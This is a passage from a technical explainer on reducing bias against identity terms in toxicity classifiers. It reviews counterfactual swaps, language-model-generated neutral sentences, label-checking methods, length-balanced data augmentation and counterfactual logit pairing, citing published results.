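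Training a toxicity classifier on HateCheck's labels would teach it to label personal abuse as safe. For a toxicity classifier, the safe examples with negative words should be about objects, as in "All cocktails like these are vile". OpenAI's model partly avoids this problem by scoring hate and harassment separately, so a sentence such as "You are selfish" can be a negative example for hate and a positive one for harassment.

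Model labels still differ from benchmark labels at this boundary. In Wang and Song's test, all four language models made the same error on 26 HateCheck sentences, when about 3 would be expected by chance. Twenty-four of the 26 sentences attacked an individual or a target outside the protected groups, as in "You are human garbage", and the models labeled them hate speech, which is an error only under HateCheck's definition.

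A policy also decides which groups count as targets of hate, which affects whether swapping groups changes a sentence's correct label. Vidgen and colleagues left men, white people and heterosexuals out of their definition of hate, so replacing "women" with "men" in a hateful sentence changes its label under their policy. Park and colleagues kept the label when they swapped male and female terms. Hartmann and colleagues paired each marginalised group with a dominant one, for instance "Being Muslim is fun" with "Being Christian is fun". Both sentences in such a pair can share a label when they are harmless, but a hateful sentence would need a different label under Vidgen and colleagues' policy if "Black" were replaced with "White".

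The wording of a definition can change which statements a model classifies as hateful. When Wang and Song put HateCheck's definition in the prompt, Hy4 Preview missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model's output cited that omission as the reason.

### Swaps that should change the label

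Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where swapping the identity term should change the toxicity score. Copying the toxic label to the second sentence trains the classifier to flag a non-toxic sentence, and forcing the two scores to be equal may train it to miss the insult in the first.

To avoid such pairs, Garg and colleagues proposed swapping groups only in harmless texts. They reasoned that an asymmetric sentence is toxic only because of the particular group it names. Suppose a sentence is an insult with one group's name and harmless with nine others. Eight of the nine possible swaps from a harmless version keep the correct label, but none of the swaps from the toxic version do. They also expected stereotypes to appear mostly in toxic comments that attack the stereotyped group.

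Some harmless texts still cause trouble. "Black power" can appear in a harmless comment, and swapping the group produces "white power", a racist slogan.

The restriction also failed to do what Garg and colleagues wanted during training. They used counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises a model for giving different scores to a text and a copy that names a different group. In the original model, swapping the group in a toxic comment changed its score by 0.241 on average. With the penalty on all comments, the change fell to 0.010. With the penalty only on harmless comments, it still fell to 0.029, so the model scored toxic pairs almost equally even though the penalty had never applied to them.

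This happened because training on harmless pairs made the model represent different groups in nearly the same way. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. The average cosine similarity between the groups' lists, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, was 0.25 in the original model and 0.81 after training with a stronger penalty on harmless comments alone. A network that represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically can hardly tell them apart in toxic sentences either.

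The lost distinction accounts for some of the missed abuse, but not most of it. A model trained with the stronger penalty on all comments missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged 27 of them to be asymmetric. The new model also corrected 20 of the original's errors, none of them asymmetric.

Developers can instead restrict which groups they swap. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) describes swapping groups only if its designers consider them equally sensitive. This restriction would rule out swapping "gay" for "straight", but it does not check whether the new group makes sense in the sentence.

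### Keeping only likely swaps

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking each sentence with a language model. Its example is a hateful statement that Mexicans should go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" keeps the same kind of attack, but the statement no longer makes sense as that kind of attack when the target is "women".

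Their filter replaces the group in a sentence with each of the other terms on a list of 77. GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, then estimates how likely each version is by adding up the log-probability of every word given the words before it:

log P(x) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The filter keeps a swapped sentence x′ only if it is at least as likely as the original x, or P(x′) ≥ P(x). For example, if the original had a log-likelihood of −42, the filter would keep a version at −41 and discard one at −47. No swaps remain if the original is more likely than every alternative, which happened for 2.9% of the posts the researchers checked from Gab, a social network.

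The filter relies on the stereotypes that GPT-2 learned from its training text. If GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to a sentence about terrorism with "Muslim" than with other groups, the filter classifies the sentence as specific to Muslims and drops the less likely swaps.

Likelihood is only a rough guide to whether the label stays the same. The filter would probably reject changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight", because the new sentence is less likely, but it would probably accept the reverse change and keep the harmless label for "That's so gay". Adding Garg and colleagues' restriction to harmless texts would not prevent this error, because the original sentence, "That's so straight", is harmless.

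Human checks moderately supported the filter. In 500 posts where the original group was the most likely one, annotators, who were also the paper's authors, picked it from four options 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another 250 posts, they chose which of two swaps better preserved the hate and the likelihood of the original. This second test is closer to what the filter has to do, but they agreed with the filter only 63.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

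The filtered swaps still worked better in training than swaps in harmless posts alone. On about 27,000 Gab posts, the F1 score for hate was 73.3 with the filter and 70.0 with the harmless-only rule. The average difference in the model's raw scores between swapped template sentences was 0.87 with the filter and 1.98 with that rule. For stereotypical sentences, the difference also fell, from 2.22 without swaps to 0.75 with the filter. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it seems to conflict with their aim of letting the classifier treat groups differently in such sentences. Garg and colleagues had considered the same effect a drawback.

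A later test in Dutch raises doubts about whether the filter works by selecting realistic sentences. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) compared the filter with dictionary swaps and two sets of swaps written by language models. The filter let through ungrammatical sentences and odd ones, such as one that changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young". The language models generally wrote better Dutch.

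Yet the classifier trained on the filtered swaps was the most consistent across groups. On short test phrases such as "hug [group]" and "destroy [group]", its average gap between groups was 0.10, compared with 0.24 before the extra training and 0.13 to 0.16 with the other methods. The filtered method also produced 49,104 new texts, more than twice as many as any other method, which may explain part of the classifier's advantage.

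The average does not show that the results differed for harmless and toxic phrases. With the filter, the gap on harmless phrases fell from 0.36 to 0.001, but the gap on toxic phrases rose from 0.11 to 0.20. The other methods raised the gap on toxic phrases more, to between 0.26 and 0.32. Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic swaps may have added noise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter produced some of the least realistic sentences but the smallest increase.

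## Generating the sentences and checking their labels

Developers can get harmless sentences from existing text, templates or a language model. The sources differ in how natural and varied the sentences are, and in how much developers can trust the harmless label.

### Three sources of harmless text

Taking sentences from existing text requires the least effort. Dixon and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. Such text is natural and covers many subjects, but it rarely reads like online comments, and an article about a persecuted group may quote abuse aimed at that group. Harmless comments from the same site as the training data would match better, but developers usually lack them.

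With templates, people can check each sentence pattern once and then fill it with every term. The label is nearly certain to be correct, except where a particular term changes the meaning. Templates provide less variety, though, since filling 50 templates with 51 terms gives 2,550 sentences but only 50 contexts.

A language model can write new sentences that contain a given term or rewrite harmful ones. Both methods produce varied text with little effort, but someone has to check the labels.

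| Source | Naturalness | Variety | Cost | Certainty that the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing text | high, but often the wrong genre | high | very low | assumed from the source |
| Templates | low | low | low | high |
| New sentences from a language model | fairly high | depends on the prompt | low, plus checking | moderate |
| Rewrites of harmful text | mixed | high | low, plus more checking | low until checked |

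In *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020) generated sentences with a language model and did not describe checking them. They listed 214 words related to groups that are often attacked. For each new sentence, they picked one of these words at random and had the model continue from it for up to 20 words. They assumed the output would be harmless because the model was trained on news, fairy tales, classic literature and similar prose. They added 25,000 of these texts to about 80,000 comments from a Russian social network.

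On their own test comments, a measure that combines the AUCs of all groups rose from 0.60 to 0.65, and the F1 score rose from 0.71 to 0.74. On two other datasets, the combined AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.58 and 0.57, respectively. The gains were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 0.65 is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking.

Zueva and colleagues did not test adding 25,000 sentences without the listed words, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from harmless uses of those words. Their list also mixed neutral names such as "Jew" with derogatory ones such as "baba", a demeaning word for a woman. A sentence that starts with an insult may well be insulting. The classifier may also have learned that longer texts are harmless, because the real comments averaged only 26 characters, or about five words.

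Generated text can add little, sometimes less than repeating some of the original examples. In *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2023) started with 500 labelled tweets, had GPT-2 write 6,000 more and kept 2,000 of those. With one dataset, the classifier's F1 score on tweets of the same kind was 0.655 without extra data, 0.692 to 0.716 with generated tweets, depending on the prompt, and 0.725 when some of the original tweets were repeated several times. With another dataset, the score was 0.904 without extra data, 0.909 to 0.913 with generated tweets and 0.900 with repetition.

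GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, and these scores measure the detection of offensive text in general, not false positives on text about particular groups. But Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, found that results differed greatly between target groups and that simpler methods could improve classification more than state-of-the-art language models. Developers should therefore also compare against a model trained with repeated examples.

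### A procedure for one term

In the earlier example, developers needed 200 more harmless comments under 100 characters that contain the word "lesbian". They could produce them as follows:

1. Choose the term and the context that fails. If the classifier wrongly flags passing mentions, ask for passing mentions. If it flags people who object to abuse, ask for those.
2. Set the length and genre to match the texts that the classifier will score.
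3. Prompt a language model for a new harmless sentence, or give it a harmful text and ask for a harmless version that keeps the group's name.
4. Check that the term is still there and has the intended sense.
5. Have a different model or a person label the sentence under the site's policy, without seeing the intended label.
6. Remove near-duplicates and anything that closely resembles a test sentence.
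7. Have people read a random sample, along with every sentence whose label is in dispute.

A prompt for the third step might be:

> Write one reader comment of 60 to 100 characters for a local news site, about an everyday subject such as buses or a school play. Mention in passing that someone is a lesbian. Do not insult anyone, quote abuse or make any claim about lesbians in general. Write the way people type online comments. Give only the comment.

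Here are two invented outputs:

| Output | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| My lesbian aunt drove the number 12 for years and it was late back then too | accept | The word describes a person, and the comment is about buses. |
| She's a lesbian but honestly really nice, she fixed my bike for free | reject | "But" implies that lesbians are not usually nice. |

A simple filter would accept the second comment because it has the right length, contains the term and uses friendly words. Whether it counts as harmful depends on the policy, but it is a poor example of a neutral context.

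Developers need to generate more sentences than they plan to keep. If 10% leave out the term, 20% of the rest fail the label check and 15% of those left are near-duplicates, 61.2% remain (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85), so getting 200 usable sentences means generating about 327.

### Sentences that lose the group's name

Language models often remove a group's name when they rewrite a sentence, and a rewrite without the name does nothing to correct the classifier's reaction to it. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, asked three open models to paraphrase about 30,000 social-media posts, using only the instruction "Paraphrase this text". Two annotators read 3,000 of the paraphrases and found that more than a third no longer mentioned the original group. Of the posts that had mentioned several kinds of identity,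 such as race and gender together, over half kept only one or none. Such paraphrases would do little to correct errors on phrases such as "black women".

The loss is especially harmful when developers train on both versions of a text. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT turn sexist sentences into harmless ones with as few changes as possible. It changed "Women have more intuition than men" to "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender." The word "women" appears only in the sexist version, so the pair strengthens the false association between the word and sexism. A program that searches for the term can detect its absence.

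Sometimes developers do want a version without the group's name, for instance to test whether the name raises the score. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, started with 200 harmless reader comments that referred to Islam. Each comment was already a neutral-context example, and the rewrite gave them something to compare it with. They tried four ways of removing the reference:

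- deleting words on a list
- replacing those words with Christian equivalents
- Polyjuice, an editing tool based on GPT-2
- LaMDA, a large Google dialogue model, instructed to "make this not about Muslims"

LaMDA and Polyjuice each produced up to 16 candidates per comment. Automatic filters required a candidate to share enough words and meaning with the original, and a small classifier estimated whether it still referred to the group. Three of the researchers then rated the best candidate. They counted it as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same label as the original and was close enough to it in meaning.

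| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Good on all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Replacing listed words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

The word list did better because most references to Islam have an obvious Christian counterpart. Its advantage disappeared with other groups. For comments about transgender people, 35.0% of the word-list replacements and 36.4% of LaMDA's rewrites were good, though Fryer and colleagues checked only 20 replacements. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" doesn't change what a comment is about, because people rarely use the phrase "cisgender athletes" except when discussing transgender athletes.

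LaMDA could make several matching changes in one comment, such as replacing "headscarves" with "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" with "Jewish man" in a comment about whether headscarves are a religious requirement. The filters often ranked a usable version too low. Across four groups, the top candidate failed for 200 comments, but for 105 of them one of the researchers found a plausible version further down the list. Counting these would have raised the success rate to 75%, so better selection might have helped as much as a better generator.

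Developers can also combine the two methods by using a word list to swap terms and a language model to vary the sentences. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap gendered words and then have Llama 3 rewrite the sentence with more context. The longer text could help a classifier that has seen harmless uses of a term only in short sentences. However, they used the method to reduce gender stereotypes in language models and did not test it on toxicity classifiers.

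They then discard the sentences that most confuse the model they want to correct. For each sentence, they sample several rephrasings, group those with the same meaning and calculate the semantic entropy:

SE(x) ≈ −(1 / |C|) × Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x)

Here Cⱼ is one group of rephrasings with the same meaning, p is the total probability of its members, and |C| is the number of groups. A high value means that the sentence is ambiguous to the model. Filtering removes the sentences with the highest values, for example the top 30%. In a toxicity classifier's training data, this could remove the most useful examples, since the classifier often needs to learn unfamiliar harmless uses of a term.

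### Rewrites that keep the hostility

The opposite failure is a rewrite that is still harmful but gets the harmless label. Sen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared edits people had written for earlier projects with edits by Polyjuice, ChatGPT and the smaller open model Flan-T5. They assumed every edit had reversed the label, trained classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested them on datasets from other sources.

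The classifier trained with human edits did best for hate speech, while the one trained with a mixture of human and automatic edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were more useful than those of the other two tools but less useful than human edits, especially for hate speech. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each tool for each task without seeing the originals. Across the three tools, 57% of the edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had not reversed the label. ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of its edits for sexism and 42% of those for hate speech.

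The lower figure is probably the better guide for neutral-context examples. In the sexism task, the tools only had to make sexist sentences harmless. In the hate-speech task, they also had to make harmless sentences hateful, which ChatGPT sometimes refused to do. Some refusals entered the training data as examples of hate speech. The researchers had searched for the phrase "As a language model", but many refusals used other words, such as "Sorry, I cannot do that".

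Mislabeling even 14% of the new sentences can harm the classifier. Suppose developers rewrite hateful comments to get their 200 harmless ones with "lesbian", but 28 are still hateful. The training data already held 48 harmful comments of that length with the word, so 28 of 76 harmful comments, or 37%, would now be labeled harmless. The classifier might then learn to miss abuse of lesbians.

A generated sentence can be very similar to the original and still have the wrong label, so similarity can't replace a label check. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, edits by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice averaged 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.67 for ChatGPT and 0.73 to 0.81 for humans. These two tools also produced most of the wrong labels.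 Recent generators still have to balance similarity against getting the right label. *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum similarity for accepting a text and uses a separate mechanism to push the text towards the intended label.

Polite wording can also hide hostility. One paraphrase in the study by Casula and colleagues turned a crude attack on queer feminists into a formal request that begins "kindly halt this conduct". A filter that looks for slurs would accept it. Paraphrasing can also make a harmless text hateful. One sarcastic post mocked the idea that brown people are barbaric for defending their homes, but the paraphrase stated it seriously.

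Almost half of the 3,000 paraphrases needed a different label from the original, usually because a hateful post had become harmless. If developers keep the old labels, they train the classifier to treat polite sentences about groups as hateful. In the paraphrases labelled hateful, words such as "woman", "homosexual" and "jewish" replaced slurs among the words most typical of the class. With corrected labels, some of these sentences could serve as neutral-context examples.

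The generators in these studies were all released by early 2024. Current models probably make fewer clumsy edits, but refusals may be harder to avoid. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 11,905 hateful posts to rewrite without the hate. The model produced no rewrite for 4,103 of them, and a second prompt produced rewrites for only 474 of those. The model may well have refused the most extreme posts most often, in which case the resulting dataset, ParaDeHate, mainly contains examples of milder hate made harmless.

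### Who checks the labels

ParaDeHate used the same model to write each rewrite and to check whether it kept the original meaning and whether it was still toxic. In a trial on an earlier dataset, Yuan and colleagues compared the model's judgements with those of other tools. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.55 for meaning and 0.72 for toxicity. The toxicity comparison was lenient because the outside classifier counted only texts scoring above 0.9 as toxic.

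ParaDeHate contains 8,276 pairs, which is exactly 11,905 − 4,103 + 474 from the published counts, so either every rewrite passed both checks or the 4,103 includes failures other than refusals. If the model approved everything it wrote, the checks did not improve the data. Yuan and colleagues used the pairs to train a model that rewrites hate speech, so their results do not show how the data would affect a classifier.

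It is a mistake to filter the generated sentences with the classifier that needs correcting. If it scores "My lesbian aunt drove the number 12" as toxic, the filter will remove that sentence and keep harmless sentences that the classifier already gets right. Its scores are still useful for deciding which sentences people should check first, because a supposedly harmless sentence with a high toxicity score is either mislabeled or one of the most useful examples for retraining.

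Casula and colleagues tested such a filter, using a classifier trained on the original posts to remove every paraphrase that it labelled differently from the source post. The share of paraphrases labelled hateful fell from 26% to between 2% and 4%. They then trained new classifiers on the paraphrases alone and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Training data | Test posts from the original dataset | HateCheck |
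|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Paraphrases without the filter | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| Paraphrases with the filter | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.35 to 0.37 |

The filter kept the paraphrases that were consistent with what the old classifier had learned, so the new classifier behaved much like the old one. The classifier trained on the unfiltered data did far better on HateCheck despite the many wrong labels, but that does not mean wrong labels are harmless. Most of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so a classifier can score higher by flagging more texts about groups, and macro-F1 does not show how many neutral statements it flags.

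A similar problem could arise in a recent method that uses neutral text in the opposite direction. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, want more toxic training examples, but language models tend to refuse or soften such requests. They therefore have a language model write neutral texts and train a smaller network to write toxic ones that differ from them. In every other training round, the network tries to reduce the following value, where N is the set of neutral texts:

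loss = average over generated texts g of [highest cosine similarity between g and any text in N]

In the remaining rounds, a second network, the discriminator, checks whether the generated texts resemble real toxic ones, which keeps the first network from producing nonsense. On four hate-speech datasets, training with the extra examples gave the best average F1 scores of the methods compared.

Li and colleagues narrow the real texts to the roughly 100 that the discriminator rates most neutral, and give these to the language model as examples of neutral text to imitate. If the discriminator has learned to associate group names with toxicity, harmless texts about those groups will be dropped. The toxic examples would then name groups more often than the neutral ones, which could strengthen the bias in a way that the reported F1 scores would not show.

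Using several models is safer. *Disarming Strategic Text*, a Microsoft study (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), uses the consensus of several language models to identify which words in a text break the rules. A model then rewrites only those words so that the text complies, and a further check keeps only rewrites whose label has changed. The group's name should remain in the text if it is not among the offending words. On advertisements and toxic comments, the method raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection quality suited to rare categories, by up to 6.3 points. This figure does not measure errors about groups separately.

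Models tend to make the same mistakes, as the four in Wang and Song's test did, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a label is correct. Their errors can also be mostly of one kind. In Becker and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged texts as hateful more often than it missed hate. A checker with that tendency would reject many good neutral-context examples, possibly the ones the classifier most needs.

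### Duplicates and human readers

A language model that receives the same prompt 300 times will often repeat itself. The 200 accepted comments might include 40 about an aunt and a bus, which would make those 40 little better than copies of a template. Casula and colleagues removed paraphrases that scored above 75 out of 100 for similarity to the original wording. Developers can use the same kind of tool to compare new sentences with one another. They should first replace every group name with a placeholder, because the tool may otherwise miss copies of a sentence that name different groups. Changing the subject in each prompt also reduces repetition.

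People still have to read some of the output, which accounts for most of the cost. In 2023, Sen and colleagues paid $162.22 for ChatGPT to attempt about 40,600 edits and label about 102,500 test texts. At one minute each, a person would need almost 680 hours just to read the edits.

A random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If readers find no wrong labels among 300 sentences, the true rate is probably below 1%. If they find 14 among 100, the true rate could be from about 8% to 22%, and developers should improve the prompt or the filters before using the data. They should draw a separate sample for each term, because a low average can hide a high error rate for one term.

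The three researchers who rated the rewrites for Fryer and colleagues were all white citizens of Western countries, and they warned that this could have affected which substitutions they considered neutral. They recommended a diverse group of reviewers who know both the task and the relevant social issues. Such reviewers would be more likely to notice what "but" implies in the comment about the "really nice" lesbian who fixed a bike.

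## Mixing the new sentences in and retraining

Once the sentences have passed the checks, developers add them to the original training data and retrain the classifier. They have to decide how many sentences to add, how long those sentences should be, and which training objective to use. The training objective is the quantity that training minimizes.

### How many sentences to add at each length

To bring a term's toxic share in a length band down to a target p, developers add h / p − n harmless sentences, where n is the number of comments in the band that contain the term and h is the number of those that are toxic. For example, if 60 short comments contain the word "lesbian" and 36 of them are toxic, developers need to add 36 / 0.096 − 60 = 315 harmless sentences to reach 9.6%, the toxic share of the whole Wikipedia dataset.

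The number of sentences to add depends heavily on the target toxicity rate. Short comments in the Wikipedia data were toxic more often than long ones. If 20% of all comments in this length band are toxic, matching that rate takes only 36 / 0.2 − 60 = 120 sentences. With 315, comments containing "lesbian" would be toxic about half as often as other comments of the same length, and the classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign that a comment is harmless. The band's toxicity rate is therefore the safer target.

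Ignoring length causes a different error. Suppose the word also appears in 300 long comments, of which 12 are toxic. A single count over all lengths calls for 48 / 0.096 − 360 = 140 sentences. If developers take them from encyclopaedia articles and they all turn out long, the result is this:

| Comments with the word | Number before | Toxic | Toxic share before | Toxic share after adding 140 long sentences |
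|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 36 | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.7% |
| All | 360 | 48 | 13.3% | 9.6% |

The total now looks balanced, but most short comments with the word are still toxic, so a model that is sensitive to length can still flag "I am a lesbian". With the same 9.6% target, calculating each length band separately gives 315 short sentences to add and no long ones, because the result for long comments is negative (12 / 0.096 − 300 = −175).

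A sentence that names two groups counts towards both terms, so developers should recount after filling the gap for each term. They should also choose the threshold again after retraining, because adding only harmless text lowers the toxic share of the dataset and may lower the model's scores.

### The Jigsaw experiment

Dixon and colleagues tested length-balanced data by training the same kind of model on three versions of the Wikipedia dataset. The first contained only the original 127,820 comments. To make the second, they added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages containing the most skewed identity terms. They added enough passages for each term and length band to make the toxic share of those examples match that of the whole dataset. To make the third, a control, they added 4,620 random Wikipedia article passages. People labelled 1,000 of the passages and found 99.5% harmless.

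The control was there to rule out the possibility that extra data of any kind, or calm encyclopaedic prose in particular, would improve the model. According to *unintended ml bias analysis*, the notes published with the code, the random passages were also roughly as long as the balanced ones. If only the balanced passages reduced the bias, the likely reason is that they contained the identity terms.

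Dixon and colleagues trained each version ten times. In the table, both AUCs are averages over the ten runs.

| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments only | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With balanced passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

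Adding the balanced passages enlarged the dataset by only 3.6%, but it cut the false positive equality difference by 29% and left the AUC on ordinary comments almost unchanged. Adding the random passages did not reduce the equality difference.

The published figures seem to be totals over the ten runs, since each of the 51 terms can contribute at most 1 and one model therefore cannot score above 51. Zhang and colleagues restate them as 7.413 for the original data and 5.294 for the balanced data. Per term, the average distance from the overall false positive rate fell from about 0.15 to about 0.10, a clear improvement, though about two-thirds of the original difference remained.

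The false negative figure also fell, although the new data contained no toxic text. But it measures only how much the false negative rates for the terms differ from one another, so it would not rise if the model began to miss more abuse of every group equally.

All the bias scores come from template sentences, and the steady AUC on ordinary comments shows only that overall performance did not drop. Borkan and colleagues later used real comments to test a model trained on length-balanced data.

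### When more data makes the classifier worse

Language models can easily generate far more than 4,620 sentences, but adding more can harm the classifier. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as OpenAI had labelled examples, and took each synthetic example's label from its prompt. If the prompt asked for undesired text, or contained only undesired examples to imitate, they labelled the output undesired. Mixing this data into the training set made the moderation model worse.

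OpenAI's researchers note that earlier studies found synthetic data helpful when only a handful of labels were available, whereas OpenAI already had a large, high-quality dataset. They suspect that noise in the synthetic data confused the model and made learning less efficient. Arithmetic supports this. When synthetic examples outnumber real ones two to one, they make up two-thirds of the training data. If 10% of their labels are wrong, almost 7% of all labels are wrong, even if every human label is correct.

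Adding a smaller, curated set of 69,000 examples to about 90,000 public ones had the opposite effect, raising the area under the precision-recall curve for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 on text from OpenAI's own users. But even this set lowered the figure for extremely graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. When OpenAI then added 60,000 labelled samples of its users' text, the figure for hate rose to 0.843. Developers who can get real harmless comments from their own site should probably spend their labelling budget on those first.

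Research on other kinds of text is consistent with OpenAI's explanation. A survey, *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), describes large benefits when labelled data is scarce and smaller ones as the amount of real data grows. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), Pecher, Cegin and colleagues trained small models to recognise topics, sentiment and users' intentions in 11 languages. A few dozen generated samples were often enough for the small models to outperform the large model that had written the samples. But the gains levelled off much sooner than with human-labelled samples, because the generated ones were less varied and less informative. In some languages, going from 150 to 200 samples lowered accuracy.

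No fixed ratio of synthetic to real data works everywhere. In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025), a model that scored students' answers did best when about 80% of its training data was synthetic (about 200 generated answers and 50 human-coded ones). OpenAI's noisy data did harm at a smaller share, about 67%. Replacing real examples is riskier than adding to them. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) kept the total size fixed and found that performance on question answering and story completion fell gradually as the generated share rose, even when the generated text made the data more diverse.

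In their 2025 hate speech experiments, Casula and Tonelli added about 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 real ones. The macro-F1 score was 0.773 without extra data and the same when they repeated the real posts. With generated posts, it ranged from 0.774 to 0.801, depending on the language model and the prompt. Simple edits to the real posts, such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random, gave 0.799. The generated posts therefore raised the score by at most 2.8 points, only 0.2 more than the simple edits did.

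Developers may gain more by covering more groups than by adding more sentences about one. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write 791,000 texts about 34 groups, then selected 67,000 for a training set balanced by group. Covering more groups and using several generators each improved results beyond what the amount of data could explain. When detectors did badly on a group, training on all groups worked better than training on extra data about that group alone. These results concern hate detection in general, so developers should still check false positives separately.

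A sensible precaution is to train with a quarter, then half, then all of the planned sentences, measuring errors on real comments each time. If the false positive rate stops falling after half of them, the rest may only add noise.

### Swapped copies or a penalty on pairs

Developers have two ways to use pairs of texts that differ only in the group named. The first, plain augmentation, adds the swapped copy as another training example with the same label. *FairLangProc* (2025), which documents a Python package of fairness methods, describes a two-sided version that keeps the original and a one-sided version that discards it. In the dataset where 60% of texts with "woman" but 10% of those with "man" were harmful, the one-sided version would reverse the two figures rather than even them out.

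With plain augmentation, the model learns from each version separately, and nothing in the objective compares the two scores. Counterfactual logit pairing does compare them. Garg and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = Σₓ J(f(x), y) + λ × Σₓ E |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the usual penalty for a score f(x) that disagrees with the label y, and x′ is the same text with a different group mentioned. The logit g(x) is the model's raw output before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1. E is the average over possible swaps, but in practice Garg and colleagues drew one random swap for each text. The number λ sets how much consistency counts compared with accuracy.

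In their example, the original model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The logit is ln(score / (1 − score)), so these scores correspond to about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. With λ = 5, the pair adds a penalty of about 39, ten times the ordinary loss of 3.9 for the first sentence. After training with that setting, the model gave both sentences 0.14, so the penalty for the pair was close to zero.

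Scoring both sentences at 0.98 would also have removed the penalty. Only the first part of the objective, which uses the labels, pushes the shared score toward the correct value. Logit pairing therefore works best alongside neutral-context examples, which name the groups and are labeled harmless.

Garg and colleagues trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms for the swaps and held out the other 12. They measured the average score change on short, harmless comments from another internet forum. The last two columns of the table give the average difference between pairs of terms in the share of harmless comments the model allowed and in the share of toxic ones it caught.

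| Training method | Score change, 35 training terms | Score change, 12 held-out terms | Difference between terms, harmless allowed | Difference between terms, toxic caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| One placeholder for all training terms | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
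| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Training on swapped copies reduced the score change on real comments by only 9% and increased it on harmless template sentences from 0.180 to 0.226. Logit pairing with λ = 1 or more almost eliminated the change for the terms used in training.

The correction was mostly limited to those terms. Even at the strongest setting, the score change for held-out terms fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. This is better generalisation than the placeholder achieved, as Garg and colleagues point out, but a developer who leaves a group off the list should expect little benefit for that group.

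With λ = 5, the model treated harmless comments about different groups more evenly but caught toxic ones less evenly, as the last column shows. It also caught fewer toxic comments that mentioned the groups. The weakest setting halved the score change for training terms and slightly improved the results in both of the last two columns, so developers should try several values of λ. The overall AUC is no help in choosing λ, because it stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

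TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes a ready-made tool for the method. In TensorFlow's guide, developers train a classifier with a bias similar to that of Perspective, which gave "I am a lesbian" a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" a score of 0.2. They first measure how often a swap changes the new classifier's decision, to see whether it needs the correction.

### Methods that need no new sentences

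Developers can also change how much the existing comments count. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang and colleagues treat the skewed dataset as a biased sample from an imaginary one in which group names do not predict the label. They correct for the sampling by giving each comment a weight:

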